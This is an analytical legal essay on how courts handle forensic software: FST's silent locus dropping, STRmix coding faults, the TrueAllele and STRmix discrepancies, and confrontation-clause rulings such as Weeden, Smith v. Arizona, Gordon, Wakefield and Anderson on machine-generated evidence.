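The New York laboratory began using FST in casework in April 2011 and took it offline almost at once because it had produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible. Programmers rewrote parts of the code, and the laboratory ran a "performance check" and resumed using the program by July, without repeating the full validation or telling the state commission that had approved it. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the laboratory used FST in about 1,350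 cases, including samples from about 50 other jurisdictions.

Outsiders found out what the code did only after a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show it to defense experts in 2016. One function removed whole loci from the calculation without telling the user. Buckleton and Curran (2020), in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*, give the rule. FST ignored a locus if the frequencies of the alleles seen there added up to more than 0.97 in any of its four populations. (John Buckleton and James Curran are STRmix developers.)

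The rule was probably meant to fix the negative ratio. Laboratories often assign rare alleles a minimum frequency, so the frequencies at a locus can add up to more than 100 percent. If they reach 102 percent, the share left for all unseen alleles is minus 2 percent, and a formula that uses that share can produce nonsense. Skipping the locus avoids the error, and a locus where nearly every common allele appears usually provides little evidence anyway. But it can still be evidence that a particular suspect did not contribute DNA, and skipping it then removes evidence that helps the defense.

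Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the effect by running FST with the function on and off on the laboratory's own 439 validation mixtures. FST dropped at least one locus in 104 of them, or 23.7 percent. The researchers then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, 28,000 comparisons in all. Dropping loci tended to raise these people's ratios. In five comparisons, the function turned a result that did not implicate the person into one that did.

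The overall effect on false matches was smaller than this suggests. The researchers' tables show 23 comparisons that wrongly favored including a person with the function on and 23 with it off, because about as many moved out of that group as into it. *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues, 2020) tested a near copy of FST's model on three-person mixtures and also found mixed results. On average, dropping a locus lowered the ratio where there were six peaks and raised it where there were five. Dropping a locus was more likely to hurt suspects with common alleles. Buckleton and Curran were among the researchers, but they had little to gain from defending FST, because the New York laboratory had already replaced it with their own program, STRmix.

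An unchanged total does not help a defendant whose own ratio went up. In *United States v. Kevin Johnson*, the gun case that opened the code to inspection, FST gave a ratio of 156 for one pistol and 66 million for another. If it had dropped one locus with a ratio of 0.1 from each calculation, the correct figures would have been about 16 and 6.6 million. On the laboratory's verbal scale, restoring that locus would have lowered the first result from "strong" support to "moderate" and left the second at "very strong".

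Eugene Lien, an official in the laboratory's DNA section, said in 2017 that the repair had not affected FST's methodology, so the laboratory did not have to submit the repair for approval. That December, the state's DNA subcommittee agreed that FST needed no new validation. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that anyone meant to disadvantage defendants, but they called the repair sloppy. Lien's position is hard to accept because the repair changed the calculation for nearly a quarter of the validation mixtures. Even if most of the changes were harmless, a defense expert who recalculated a case from the published method would have got a different number, with no way to know why.

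In January 2022, the New Jersey Appellate Division ruled that the trial court should not have admitted the FST result against Rochat. Only the New York laboratory had ever used the program, and the court held that its internal validation and the subcommittee's approval did not clearly establish general acceptance among scientists. It also rejected the laboratory's testing method for very small samples, reversed the murder conviction and ordered a new trial. The judges cited the dropped loci as a warning about relying on validation studies, but did not need to decide whether FST had dropped any in Rochat's case.

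### STRmix's coding errors

STRmix has had errors too, and its developers handled them more openly. Queensland's health department, which runs the state's forensic laboratory, pointed out a problem in December 2014. The developers say they issued a corrected version within a week and told all their customers (STRmix, 2016).

The error arose only when the analyst treated a mixture as coming from three or four people, one of them known, and usually only when that was more people than the peaks required. It could raise or lower the ratio about tenfold. The developers' testers could reproduce it by deliberately entering too many contributors, so whether the fault in the code affected a result depended on the number the analyst chose.

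The press report of at least sixty affected Queensland cases is difficult to check. The developers say the article contained factual errors, but their statement does not list them and gives figures only for other places. Forensic Science South Australia found 15 affected calculations among about 17,000 in which the corrected ratio favored the defendant, and it reissued five statements covering six ratios. New Zealand's government forensic institute found seven profiles worth reviewing among about 3,700 and reissued nothing.

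The largest of the six South Australian changes cut a ratio 25-fold, from about 12.6 million to 500,000. Another ratio fell from 2 to 1, from slight support to none. Most juries would take 12.6 million and 500,000 to mean the same thing, and the developers say they know of no false matches or retrials caused by the error. But the 15 calculations include only those where the correction helped the defendant, so they don't show how often the error had understated the evidence.

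STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, lists fifteen coding faults that affected the ratio, most of which changed it less than tenfold. One fault in older versions gave every calculation begun between midnight and 1 a.m. the same *seed*, the number that starts the random sampling, so runs that should have varied independently did not. In another fault, very long calculations exceeded the largest number the program could store (about 2.15 billion steps). This usually stopped the run with an error message, but in rare cases the run finished and could exclude a person who had left DNA. The developers fixed that fault and later reintroduced it by accident while making the code faster.

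The list of fifteen faults is a point in STRmix's favor, even though it can look worse than having no list and an opposing lawyer will read it aloud. An outside laboratory found the first fault by repeating calculations by hand. An analyst can look up whether the version used in an old case had a relevant fault, which nobody could have done for FST before 2016.

### The Hillary prosecution

The murder of 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York, led to a dispute over two programs. Analysts found what might be a mixture of DNA in scrapings from under the fingernails of Phillips's left hand, but could neither include nor exclude the suspect, Oral Nicholas Hillary, as a contributor. Beginning in 2013, the state police laboratory had Cybergenetics analyze the data with TrueAllele, and the result was inconclusive. Prosecutors charged Hillary anyway in 2014. At their request, the laboratory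 then sent the data to New Zealand to be analyzed with STRmix, according to Judge Felix Catena's *Decision and Order* (2016).

Judge Catena excluded the STRmix result that prosecutors wanted to use at trial. STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* quotes his reason, which was that the state police laboratory had never validated STRmix on its own data, as Buckleton had acknowledged. Catena did not find that STRmix itself was unreliable.

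Mark Perlin, the head of Cybergenetics, made a more specific criticism in a statement that the defense gave the court. According to Cybergenetics, he said that Buckleton had run STRmix with a threshold of 50 rfu, which left out peaks between 30 and 50 rfu that might have helped Hillary. He added that STRmix was validated for a threshold of 30 rfu and would exclude Hillary at that setting. Perlin sells a competing program, so his word alone is not enough to establish this, but anyone with the original data could check it by running STRmix at both thresholds.

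Prosecutors had also planned to present an older statistic for the fingernail DNA, but Catena excluded it too. They asked him to reconsider. According to a second *Decision and Order* (2016), from that September, the defense pointed out that Buckleton, the prosecution's own expert, thought the statistic unfair to Hillary. Catena later acquitted Hillary after a trial without a jury.

It was reasonable for prosecutors to try a second program because the first was inconclusive. But if they could keep trying programs until one gave a useful number, the jury would need to hear about the earlier attempts. A sound rule would require choosing the program, threshold and number of contributors before comparing the mixture with any suspect, and reporting every run.

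### Thompson's comparison

STRmix and TrueAllele were both used to analyze the same evidence in a federal drug case in California. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reports that both programs favored the explanation that the defendant had not contributed DNA. STRmix calculated a ratio of 24 in favor of that explanation, while TrueAllele calculated ratios from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

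The gap is at least 50,000-fold, which would matter greatly if the numbers had pointed toward the defendant instead. If the odds that he had left the DNA started at 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 24 would raise them to about 1 to 417, while a ratio of 1.2 million would raise them to 120 to 1.

William Thompson, who studies how courts and analysts use forensic evidence, examined the loci one by one. He attributed the gap to differences in the programs' models, thresholds and estimates of how much DNA each person left, and to an improvised method that TrueAllele used at some loci. He concluded that such results depend on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and that reports and testimony often present them misleadingly.

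Both companies' experts replied that Thompson had compared results from different inputs. Cybergenetics (2023) argued that TrueAllele had used all the data while STRmix saw only about 10 percent of it, and that both programs were right. Its researchers also found that STRmix pointed more strongly toward exclusion when they gave it more peaks. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson*, a reply whose authors include STRmix's developers, likewise found that the outputs became more similar when the inputs did. (Cybergenetics also noted that the prosecutor had hired Thompson, who therefore had a side in the case, as did Cybergenetics, whose result helped the defense.)

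It is unusual for competitors to agree on this, and they are probably right that most of the gap came from the input. That answers the charge that one of the programs was broken, but it makes the choice of input more important. An analyst decided which peaks to enter into STRmix, and that choice affected the ratio far more than the Queensland coding error did. The models may still account for some of the difference, since "more similar" does not mean identical.

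Thompson proposed varying the threshold in casework to see how much the answer changes. This would have been informative in the Hillary case. It would also give an analyst several numbers to choose from, so it would work only if the report included all of them.

### What the validation studies can support

To validate a program, a laboratory mixes DNA from known people, runs the software, and compares the ratios for contributors with those for non-contributors. The New York laboratory tested FST on its 439 mixtures against 1,246 non-contributors. It reported that, of more than 500,000 comparisons, 0.03 percent wrongly favored inclusion.

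If a program of this kind calculates its ratios correctly, the average ratio for people who did not contribute is 1. No more than one such person in 1,000 should therefore get a ratio of 1,000 or more, since a higher proportion would push the average above 1. The 28,000 comparisons by Matthews and colleagues could have included up to 28 ratios that high and still passed this check, but they included only one, even with FST dropping loci.

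Laboratories cannot check the largest ratios this way. Testing whether ratios of 71.2 million are overstated would take hundreds of millions of comparisons, and the results still would not cover kinds of samples the laboratory had left out. Shapiro objected that the New York laboratory had based its drop-out rates on high-quality cheek swabs, while casework involves degraded traces. Coyle testified that when the laboratory damaged test samples with ultraviolet light, FST could not distinguish people who had touched an item from people who had not.

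FST made far more errors in the other direction. About one in five true contributors in the validation mixtures got a ratio below 1, and about one in six got a ratio of more than 100 to 1 against having contributed. The result of 575 to 1 against Rochat is therefore weaker evidence that he did not contribute than it sounds.

NIST reviewed the evidence for all such programs and concluded in a 2021 draft report that too little data was public for outsiders to assess their reliability. Several laboratories responded that accreditors had already inspected their validation studies, and offered to show the studies to the reviewers privately. The reviewers declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

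In the final version, published in December 2024, Butler and colleagues call the software's approach the best available tool for interpreting mixtures and see many advantages in programs that use peak heights. But they warn against applying a general statement of reliability to a particular case, because samples vary in too many ways. Laboratories agree on good samples from one person, they note, but have repeatedly produced a wide range of results when given the same mixture. They recommend that a laboratory show how its method performs on known samples as complex as the one in the case. For the sink swab in Rochat's case, that would mean testing two-person mixtures of about 25 picograms, degraded as much as the swab and analyzed with the same settings.

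## Whose statement a machine report is

A shot location, a ranked list of faces and a likelihood ratio can all be presented to a jury as a machine's report. If that description is right, a defendant cannot exclude them under the hearsay rule or the right of confrontation, because both concern what people assert. Courts have accepted this reasoning for plain instrument readings, but it is much less convincing when a person has first chosen, relabeled or recalculated the result.

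### The argument, step by step

1. The hearsay rule and the right of confrontation cover only statements.
2. Only a person can make a statement.
3. A machine produced this output, and no person did.
4. The output is therefore not a statement, and the defendant has nobody to cross-examine about it.

The claim that only people make statements is fairly secure. It follows from Rule 801's definition, and courts have generally read "witnesses" in the Sixth Amendment to mean people. In *United States v. Moon* (2008), a federal appeals court asked, "how could one cross-examine a gas chromatograph?", referring to an instrument that separates a chemical mixture into its parts. Cross-examination exposes lies, bad memory and careless observation. An instrument can be wrong, but a lawyer learns more about its errors by testing it than cross-examination would reveal.

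The weak point in the argument is the claim that no person produced the output. But people write every program and choose what goes into it, so human involvement alone can't make the output a person's statement. Otherwise the time on a wristwatch would be the watchmaker's statement. A better test is whose word the jury has to take. A juror who believes that a sound reached a microphone at 2:32:52 is trusting a clock. In the Michael Williams case, the software had labeled the sound a firecracker, so a juror who believed the word "gunshot" would have been trusting the reviewer. When the reviewer and the software agree, the juror may be relying on either one, and a report with a single label doesn't show which.

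A person's selection from a machine's results is harder to classify. A detective who forwards the seventh face on a list has not clearly asserted anything until he writes "positive match". But an analyst who excludes a microphone from a location calculation implies that it picked up an echo, even if she never writes that down.

Massachusetts courts divide computer records into those a computer generates by itself, those that store a person's words, and hybrids of the two. Most gunshot and DNA reports are hybrids. Pennsylvania's highest court considered a simpler record in *Commonwealth v. Wallace* (2023) and held that location data from an ankle monitor is not hearsay. Justice David Wecht agreed that the data was admissible but thought his colleagues had gone too far, because many supposedly computer-generated statements involve human input, according to the Federalist Society's *Pennsylvania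 Supreme Court Holds GPS Data Is Not Hearsay*.

Even when a person made the statement, prosecutors can still argue that the right of confrontation does not apply because the statement was not testimonial, since its main purpose was to deal with an emergency. The outcome of Pennsylvania's leading case on gunshot alerts depended on that argument.

### *Commonwealth v. Weeden*

*Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden* (Todd 2023), the majority opinion by the state's chief justice, describes a shooting on a Pittsburgh street on December 15, 2018. Weeden used his car to block one carrying his former girlfriend, another woman and an eight-year-old girl. He pulled at the locked passenger door, the girl yelled "gun", and the driver reversed away. The women heard four shots, and two hit their car. ShotSpotter reported two possible gunshots on Shadeland Avenue, and police went there before the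 women reached a police station.

Officers found no physical evidence of gunfire at the scene, in Weeden's home or in his car, though a detective photographed what he took to be bullet damage to the women's car. Two witnesses testified that Weeden had spent the evening with them.

At Weeden's trial, prosecutors introduced a ShotSpotter Investigative Lead Summary through Richard Baumgart, a detective who had trained on the system but had not helped prepare the summary or investigate the shooting. Baumgart said the company's reviewers normally listen to each sound, but he was not sure that anyone had reviewed this data. The summary was dated July 3, 2019, more than six months after the shooting. The jury convicted Weeden, and the judge sentenced him to 10 to 20 years.

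Weeden argued on appeal that he should have been able to question whoever had reviewed the sounds. The trial judge answered that Weeden had not identified such a person. In *Com. v. Weeden* (2021), the Pennsylvania Superior Court accepted in full the argument that the summary was a machine's statement. It reasoned that a computer had generated the summary and nobody had amended it, so there was no author to cross-examine. The court added that the summary was also not testimonial, because it had been used to respond to an emergency.

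The state supreme court upheld the conviction in November 2023 on the emergency ground alone. Todd compared the data to a 911 call, which the U.S. Supreme Court has treated as a request for help. ShotSpotter had sent the time, place and number of shots within seconds so that officers could respond, and nobody had yet named Weeden as the shooter. In a footnote, Todd left undecided whether a purely machine-made statement can ever raise a confrontation issue and whether this summary was purely machine-made. Mazzone reads the majority as holding that the analyst's work did not make the document a human one, but that reading can't be right because the footnote leaves the question open. Prosecutors in later cases therefore can't cite *Weeden* as holding that a reviewer's judgment counts as the machine's statement.

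Todd dismissed the six-month gap as irrelevant because, in her view, printing stored data is like copying a 911 recording onto a disc for trial. That comparison works if the July document contained only what the company had sent in December. But Baumgart testified that operators may later add information from the officers who responded. Such an addition would look much less like a call for help, and no witness at the trial could say whether anyone had made one.

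Wecht (2023) concurred reluctantly in *Commonwealth v. Weeden*. He thought the gap gave Weeden "at least a colorable argument" that someone had created the document for court, but he rejected it because nothing in the record suggested that the July date was anything but a printing date. This seems to put the burden on the wrong party, since prosecutors offered the document and called no one who could explain how the company had made it.

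Wecht was firmer about the human role. The summary included a disclaimer that the company's forensic engineers had not reviewed the data, that the count and location could change if they did, and that police should use the document only for "initial investigative purposes". It also included a note that the list of individual shots might not match the count on the front page "if an Incident Reviewer adjusted the round count". A reader can tell from these statements that someone could have changed the number, but not whether anyone did.

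Wecht concluded that someone had, because the summary came with three audio files and listed two shots. That inference is shaky, since several sensors normally record the same event and three files need not mean three bangs. Also, according to the note, the list of individual shots was automatic and the front-page count was the one a reviewer might adjust, the reverse of Wecht's reading. His main point doesn't depend on that inference, though, because the summary gave the email address of the employee who published the incident, whom Weeden could have confronted.

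One open question was why the summary recorded two shots when the women heard four. Another was the time, which Todd gives as 7:43 p.m. and Wecht, citing the same document, gives as 2:43 p.m. A clock conversion likely explains the difference, since Pittsburgh is five hours behind universal time in winter. A company witness could probably have settled the time easily.

Wecht found it hard to justify a rule that keeps out an untested sworn affidavit while letting in a document whose own maker warns against relying on it, but he believed that U.S. Supreme Court precedent left him no choice. Brobson (2023), who wrote a second concurrence in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden*, was uneasy about the trial judge's hearsay ruling, which was not before the court, and suggested that the state's rules committee study computer-generated evidence.

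The majority's reasoning suits the alert better than the printed summary, which the company advertises to prosecutors as litigation support, as Wecht pointed out.

### When a substitute testifies

A chemist's drug test or a DNA report is seldom written to help in an emergency, so prosecutors usually need its author in court. If the author has left the laboratory, prosecutors often call a colleague instead. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) limits that colleague's testimony.

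Police found Jason Smith in a shed with what appeared to be a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, a state analyst, tested eight items, wrote notes and signed a report, then left the laboratory before trial. Prosecutors called Greggory Longoni, who had no previous connection to the case, to testify in her place. He read her records, told the jury which tests she had run and what precautions she had taken, and gave an "independent opinion" that matched hers.

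Arizona's courts had allowed this on the theory that Rast's notes were admitted only to explain Longoni's opinion, not as proof. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected that theory because the jury could rely on Longoni's opinion only if it accepted Rast's statements about her work as true. Kagan wrote that Longoni had become Rast's "mouthpiece". A substitute analyst may still explain how a laboratory normally works, or answer a hypothetical question if prosecutors prove the assumed facts some other way.

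The Court left the Arizona courts to decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial, and observed that analysts write some records for quality control or as reminders to themselves. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed only with the result. He complained that the majority was reviving the long hypothetical questions that lawyers had abandoned for good reason, and quoted a rambling one from the trial of President Garfield's assassin.

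A Massachusetts court applied the ruling to an instrument printout in September 2025. Elana Gordon, a lawyer, had delivered sixty-one orange strips to a jail inmate in envelopes that supposedly held legal papers. Kimberly Dunlap tested one strip and identified it as Suboxone, a controlled drug used to treat opioid addiction. Dunlap had left the laboratory by the trial, so her supervisor, Carrie LaBelle, testified instead. LaBelle was better placed than Longoni to testify about the work because she had formally reviewed Dunlap's file.

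In *Commonwealth v. Elana Gordon*, Wendlandt (2025) wrote for the majority that the instrument's printout was not testimonial hearsay, because a machine had made it. But LaBelle had not seen Dunlap prepare the sample, and only Dunlap's notes connected the printout to a strip from the jail. The court therefore found that LaBelle's opinion was independent "in name only" and vacated the conviction.

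Justices Serge Georges and Frank Gaziano thought the majority had read *Smith* too broadly. They reasoned that a qualified expert who interprets raw data is giving her own opinion, and the defense can cross-examine her about it. But they agreed that the conviction could not stand, because without Dunlap's notes the jury couldn't tell that the data came from Gordon's strips. The majority did not decide whether an expert could testify from raw data alone. The two sides are closer than their language suggests. In practice, they differ on whether the substitute expert may name the drug before someone else proves where the sample came from.

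The same problem arises with DNA software. Suppose one analyst swabs a gun and runs the instrument, and a second enters the resulting peaks into STRmix. The second can explain the choice of threshold and number of contributors, and can rerun the calculation in front of the defense expert. But the likelihood ratio is evidence about the gun only if the first analyst labeled the right tube. If the first analyst is unavailable, the second cannot repeat the steps that connect the data to the crime.

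DNA laboratories often divide the work among more people than that, and the Massachusetts court expressly left such cases undecided. Sharp (2026), in *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams*, calls the Supreme Court's decision well reasoned but argues that it has created new confrontation questions. New York's top court has tried to identify the step that matters most. According to Accurso, in *New York Court of Appeals Reverses Conviction*, it reversed a Queens robbery conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the testifying analyst was sufficiently involved in the final step, generating the DNA profile.

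Michael Cassidy, a law professor who filed a brief in *Gordon*, said that under such rules laboratories would need two analysts on every test in case one left, or prosecutors would have to do without the evidence. Radha Natarajan of the New England Innocence Project answered that people in Massachusetts know better than anyone why analysts need questioning, after the scandals involving the drug chemists Annie Dookhan and Sonja Farak. *SJC curtails substitution of forensic expert witnesses* (Olson, 2025) reports both views. Cassidy's warning is serious when testing has used up a DNA swab, but weaker in Gordon's case, where another chemist could have tested the sixty remaining strips.

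### *People v. Wakefield*: is the software a witness?

John Wakefield's lawyers tried to use the machine-statement argument for the defense. Prosecutors used TrueAllele to link Wakefield to DNA from the scene of a murder and robbery, and a Schenectady jury convicted him of both crimes. During the trial, in March 2015, his lawyers asked for the program's source code on the ground that the code "is the declarant", meaning the maker of the statement, and so the witness against him. The district attorney's reply called the argument completely novel (Carney, 2015).

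A state appeals court took a middle position in 2019. According to the New York Appellate Digest's *The Source Code Used to Connect DNA from the Murder Scene*, it held that the TrueAllele report was testimonial because it implicated Wakefield, but that the source code, as a form of artificial intelligence, had not made the statement. Mark Perlin had testified for the prosecution, and a passage quoted by his company, Cybergenetics, concludes that Wakefield was therefore able to confront "his true accuser".

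In *People v Wakefield*, New York's highest court upheld the conviction (DiFiore, 2022). The court held that Wakefield had no right to the program's code, either to challenge the program's general acceptance or to confront the witnesses against him. A concurring opinion suggested that, in some future case, a protective order could let defense experts read the code without making it public (New York Appellate Digest, 2022).

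Source code is hard to treat as a witness's statement, because programmers write it before the crime and it contains no claim about any defendant. The program's output is easier to treat that way, because the ratio did concern Wakefield. The courts responded that a person was responsible for that ratio and took questions about it.

This answer depends heavily on who the person is. Perlin could defend the design of his own program, but an ordinary laboratory analyst who can explain the settings often can't explain the code. Even skillful cross-examination of such an analyst would probably not have revealed that FST was dropping loci.

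### Testing a machine by other means

Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a general theory of this problem in *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal. She argues that courts are wrong to ask whether a machine can make a statement. The law tests human statements because jurors depend on the speaker's credibility, and jurors depend on a machine in much the same way when they accept an output they can't check. The machine's design, an unclear output or faulty analysis may mislead them.

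Roth does not propose putting a computer on the stand. She looks for tests that suit a machine:

- rules for how people design and operate it
- access for the defense before trial
- a direct check on its reliability
- the use of its past errors and inconsistent results to discredit it
- instructions to jurors about its weaknesses
- in some cases, a requirement of other evidence

She also argues that a machine can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, and that the right to confront witnesses should then guarantee a meaningful chance to discredit it, even if no one can cross-examine it.

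Under her approach, the defense in the Williams case could present the 98 percent firecracker label much as it would present a witness's earlier, contradictory account. Jurors would probably learn more from that than from an hour of questions to an analyst who had only read the result.

The constitutional part of the proposal is the most vulnerable. A machine can't take an oath and has no demeanor for jurors to judge, and the abuse that led to the confrontation right was the use of absent people's sworn statements. In *Weeden*, Pennsylvania's attorney general argued that courts should test computers through authentication, which was designed for mechanical processes. But Wecht had already written in *Wallace* that authentication offers too little protection when people have contributed to the output.

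Roth's proposal also carries a risk for defendants. Until 2004, courts could admit an absent witness's statement if a judge found it reliable enough. *Crawford* ended that practice, holding that the Constitution requires reliability to be tested by cross-examination. If validation and disclosure replaced confrontation, prosecutors might offer a low error rate instead of calling the analyst who chose the data. That risk disappears if courts require validation and disclosure in addition to cross-examination of the people who selected, labeled or recalculated the machine's output. Breath testers and thermometers would need lighter requirements, or studies of ordinary instruments would delay trials.

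### From untouched printout to reworked report

The table runs from the least human contribution to the most. All but the last row describe rulings.

| What the jury receives | What a person contributed | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle-monitor location data | Nothing case-specific in the reading itself | Not hearsay (*Wallace*) |
| Chromatograph printout | Preparation of the sample | Not testimonial hearsay by itself (*Gordon*) |
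| Certificate that a breath tester works | A technician's test and signature | A person's statement, but not testimonial (*Commonwealth v. Dyarman*, Pennsylvania, 2013) |
| Gunshot summary | A reviewer's decision, in under a minute, that the sound was gunfire | Not testimonial, whether or not a person made it (*Weeden*) |
| TrueAllele report | An expert's use and interpretation of the program | Testimonial, but the expert testified (*Wakefield*, 2019) |
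| Supervisor's opinion based on an absent analyst's notes | The analyst's account of her tests | Barred (*Gordon*) |
| Signed drug certificate without the analyst | The analyst's conclusion | Barred (*Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2009) |
| Reworked gunshot location | Removal of echoes days later, at police request | Author testified in *Rios*, so the court did not have to rule on his absence |

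Courts look mainly at when a person made a statement and what it was for, not at how much human judgment went into it. A reviewer who interprets an ambiguous bang can therefore stay away from court, while a chemist who records which solvent she used may have to appear. The count that Robert Bresler revised in the Simmons case is closer to the chemist's notes than to the alert in *Weeden*. Although he revised it the same night, the shooting was over, and police were asking how many shots someone had fired. The report that Ronald Cayabyab prepared for the *Rios* murder investigation is an easier case, and prosecutors probably could not have used it without his testimony.

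## When a court treats the output as reliable

Before an analyst such as Cayabyab testifies to a jury, a judge may have to decide whether the analysis is sound enough for jurors to hear. That decision involves three questions, and judges often treat their answer to the first as if it settled the other two.

1. Is the method sound?
2. Did people apply it soundly to this evidence?
3. If someone changed the result, is the changed result still sound?

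In *Rios*, the Pittsburgh test supports the method, but the software evidently applied it badly by relying on echoes, and nobody had measured how well analysts such as Cayabyab correct that error.

Two of Rule 702's four conditions, reliable methods and reliable application, match the first two questions. The rule doesn't mention later changes, but a judge can still address them by treating the software and the person who corrects it as a single method and asking for tests of the two together. The software's accuracy alone doesn't show how accurate the corrected labels are. Suppose software labels 90 of 100 sounds correctly and a reviewer changes 12 labels. If the reviewer fixes all ten errors and spoils two correct labels, 98 end up right. If the reviewer fixes three errors and spoils nine correct labels, only 84 do.

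Federal judges often left the jury to decide whether evidence was reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that it amended Rule 702 in 2023 because many courts and lawyers had treated the rule's requirements as a matter of how much weight the evidence deserved. The judge is supposed to decide first whether the party offering the evidence has met those requirements.

### Three gunshot rulings

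In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeals court reversed because the trial judge had admitted ShotSpotter evidence without first holding the hearing the state requires for new scientific techniques. California's test comes from *People v. Kelly*, a 1976 decision that built on *Frye*. The party offering the evidence must show that scientists generally accept the technique, that a qualified expert supports it, and that the people involved followed correct scientific procedures in the particular case. The last requirement matters for reworked reports because a prosecutor can't satisfy it with the system's general record.

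In *Hardy*, the court objected that the trial judge had skipped the reliability inquiry. It did not find ShotSpotter unreliable, and a later judge could hold the hearing and admit the evidence.

In *J.A.R. v. State* (2023), an appeals court in Florida, which follows *Daubert*, upheld the use of ShotSpotter evidence against a juvenile. The two decisions are compatible because appeals courts generally defer to a trial judge's view of technical evidence once the judge has considered it. A ruling like *J.A.R.* therefore means that one judge had adequate grounds on one record. Another judge with a fuller record, or with a revised location instead of an ordinary alert, could reasonably decide differently.

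In *State v. Thornton* (2020), a *lay witness*, who testifies to facts and not as an expert, presented the ShotSpotter evidence to a Louisiana court. An officer can testify as a lay witness that an alert came in and that a patrol car went to the address, because the officer knows both firsthand. But if prosecutors use the alert to prove that someone fired a gun there, jurors have to trust the software and the reviewer, and a lay witness can't establish that either is reliable. A court can admit lay testimony about an alert without ruling on reliability, so it is a mistake to count *Thornton* alongside *J.A.R.* as a second finding that the system is reliable.

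### The gun in the bag

*United States v. Anderson* contains much more reasoning about reliability than the gunshot cases. Pennsylvania State Police searched a bedroom under a warrant and found Hunter Anderson, who was on parole, and a bag that held a gun, two loaded magazines and his ID. They swabbed the gun and took a DNA sample from Anderson. The state police laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not say with scientific certainty whether any of it was his.

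Police then turned to Cybergenetics, which received the laboratory's data files but no biological material. Its program, TrueAllele, calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion favoring Anderson over another Caucasian person as a contributor.

The trial judge ruled the result admissible after a two-day hearing in which the company's founder testified for the government and two experts testified for Anderson. Anderson pleaded guilty to illegal gun possession but kept his right to appeal that ruling, and was sentenced to 78 months. In March 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*. Bove (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that the program was "reliable enough" and that Anderson's criticisms belonged in cross-examination at trial, though no jury considered them because he had pleaded guilty.

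The state laboratory's failure to reach a conclusion was less damaging to the government than it sounds. In the Hillary case, prosecutors had an inconclusive result from one program and went looking for another. The laboratory in Anderson's case had not used such software at all, and laboratories buy these programs mainly because people struggle to untangle mixtures by hand. Police had also found the gun with Anderson's ID, so other evidence already pointed to him.

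### The evidence that TrueAllele works

The panel considered five factors from *Daubert*: whether anyone can test the method, its error rate, the standards that govern it, peer review and general acceptance. The government did well on all of them.

It identified 42 validation studies. Eight had been peer-reviewed, including one on mixtures from up to ten people. The founder had helped write seven of the eight. Bove considered this a subject for cross-examination because the reviewers were independent and anonymous. That fairly answers the concern about biased reviewing, but reviewers don't normally repeat a paper's experiments, so the seven studies are still mostly the company's account of its own product.

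On acceptance, the founder testified that about 400 organizations, including more than 250 defense teams, had used the program over more than 25 years, and that courts had admitted its results in 37 American cases. Anderson's experts replied that computer scientists and software engineers did not accept it. The panel held that the relevant community was forensic DNA analysis, partly because scientists in every field use software and it saw no natural limit to Anderson's argument. For the same reason, it would not require TrueAllele to meet the standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The panel was right that a judge shouldn't settle a dispute over engineering standards, but its choice of community is a problem because geneticists are not trained to find coding faults such as FST's dropped loci.

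Anderson also argued that nobody had shown the state laboratory followed the standards for such software or was calibrated to use TrueAllele. The Hillary judge had excluded a STRmix result for a similar reason, because the state laboratory had never validated the program on its own data. The Third Circuit answered that Pennsylvania's laboratory only extracted, copied and measured the DNA, and that Anderson had not challenged those steps. This settles who had to meet the software standards but not whether the program had been tested on data like this laboratory's. Such testing matters because the size of stutter peaks and background noise depends on the chemistry and instrument that produced them.

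The panel also considered the NIST review of DNA mixture methods by Butler and colleagues. In *United States v. Russell* (2024), another federal appeals court had relied heavily on NIST's 2021 draft when it faulted a trial judge for admitting STRmix evidence without a hearing. Bove pointed out that the final version dropped the draft's concern about a lack of established criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. It kept the warning that too little data is public for an outside assessment, but he answered that outside review beyond peer review had never been decisive under *Daubert*. That is correct as a statement of law, but the panel was deciding whether one prosecutor had shown enough to reach a jury, so its ruling doesn't settle the NIST reviewers' question of whether the public can check these programs.

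### What 0.005 percent means

The error rate came from a 2014 study the founder conducted with the Virginia Department of Forensic Science. The study found that TrueAllele had a false positive rate of 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000. He estimated that analysts who interpret mixtures by hand go wrong in 2 to 6 percent of comparisons. The study also found that false positives became rarer as the ratio rose, and he estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion for a ratio like Anderson's.

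The last figure can't be a measurement like the first, because no laboratory can test ratios that large. The estimate is about thirteen times lower than the ceiling of one stranger in 11.5 trillion. That ceiling applies if the program calculates its ratios correctly, which was the point in dispute.

Neither figure covers ordinary mistakes. Suppose a laboratory switches two swabs once in 100,000 cases. That error would be more than a billion times as common as one in 146 trillion, and it would make an innocent person look guilty with the same enormous ratio. A juror who heard only the smaller number would badly underestimate the risk. Anderson made a similar argument about the people who operate the software. The panel called it speculation because his lawyers had not identified any such mistake in his case.

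### Analyst discretion and source code

Nobody disputed that TrueAllele's operators make choices. They enter the number of contributors, set parameters for how badly the DNA has degraded, and decide how many times to run the program. "Discretion is not a dealbreaker," Bove wrote. The same court had accepted fingerprint comparison in 2004 even though examiners relied on a subjective, sliding standard, and he considered TrueAllele's operators more constrained than those examiners.

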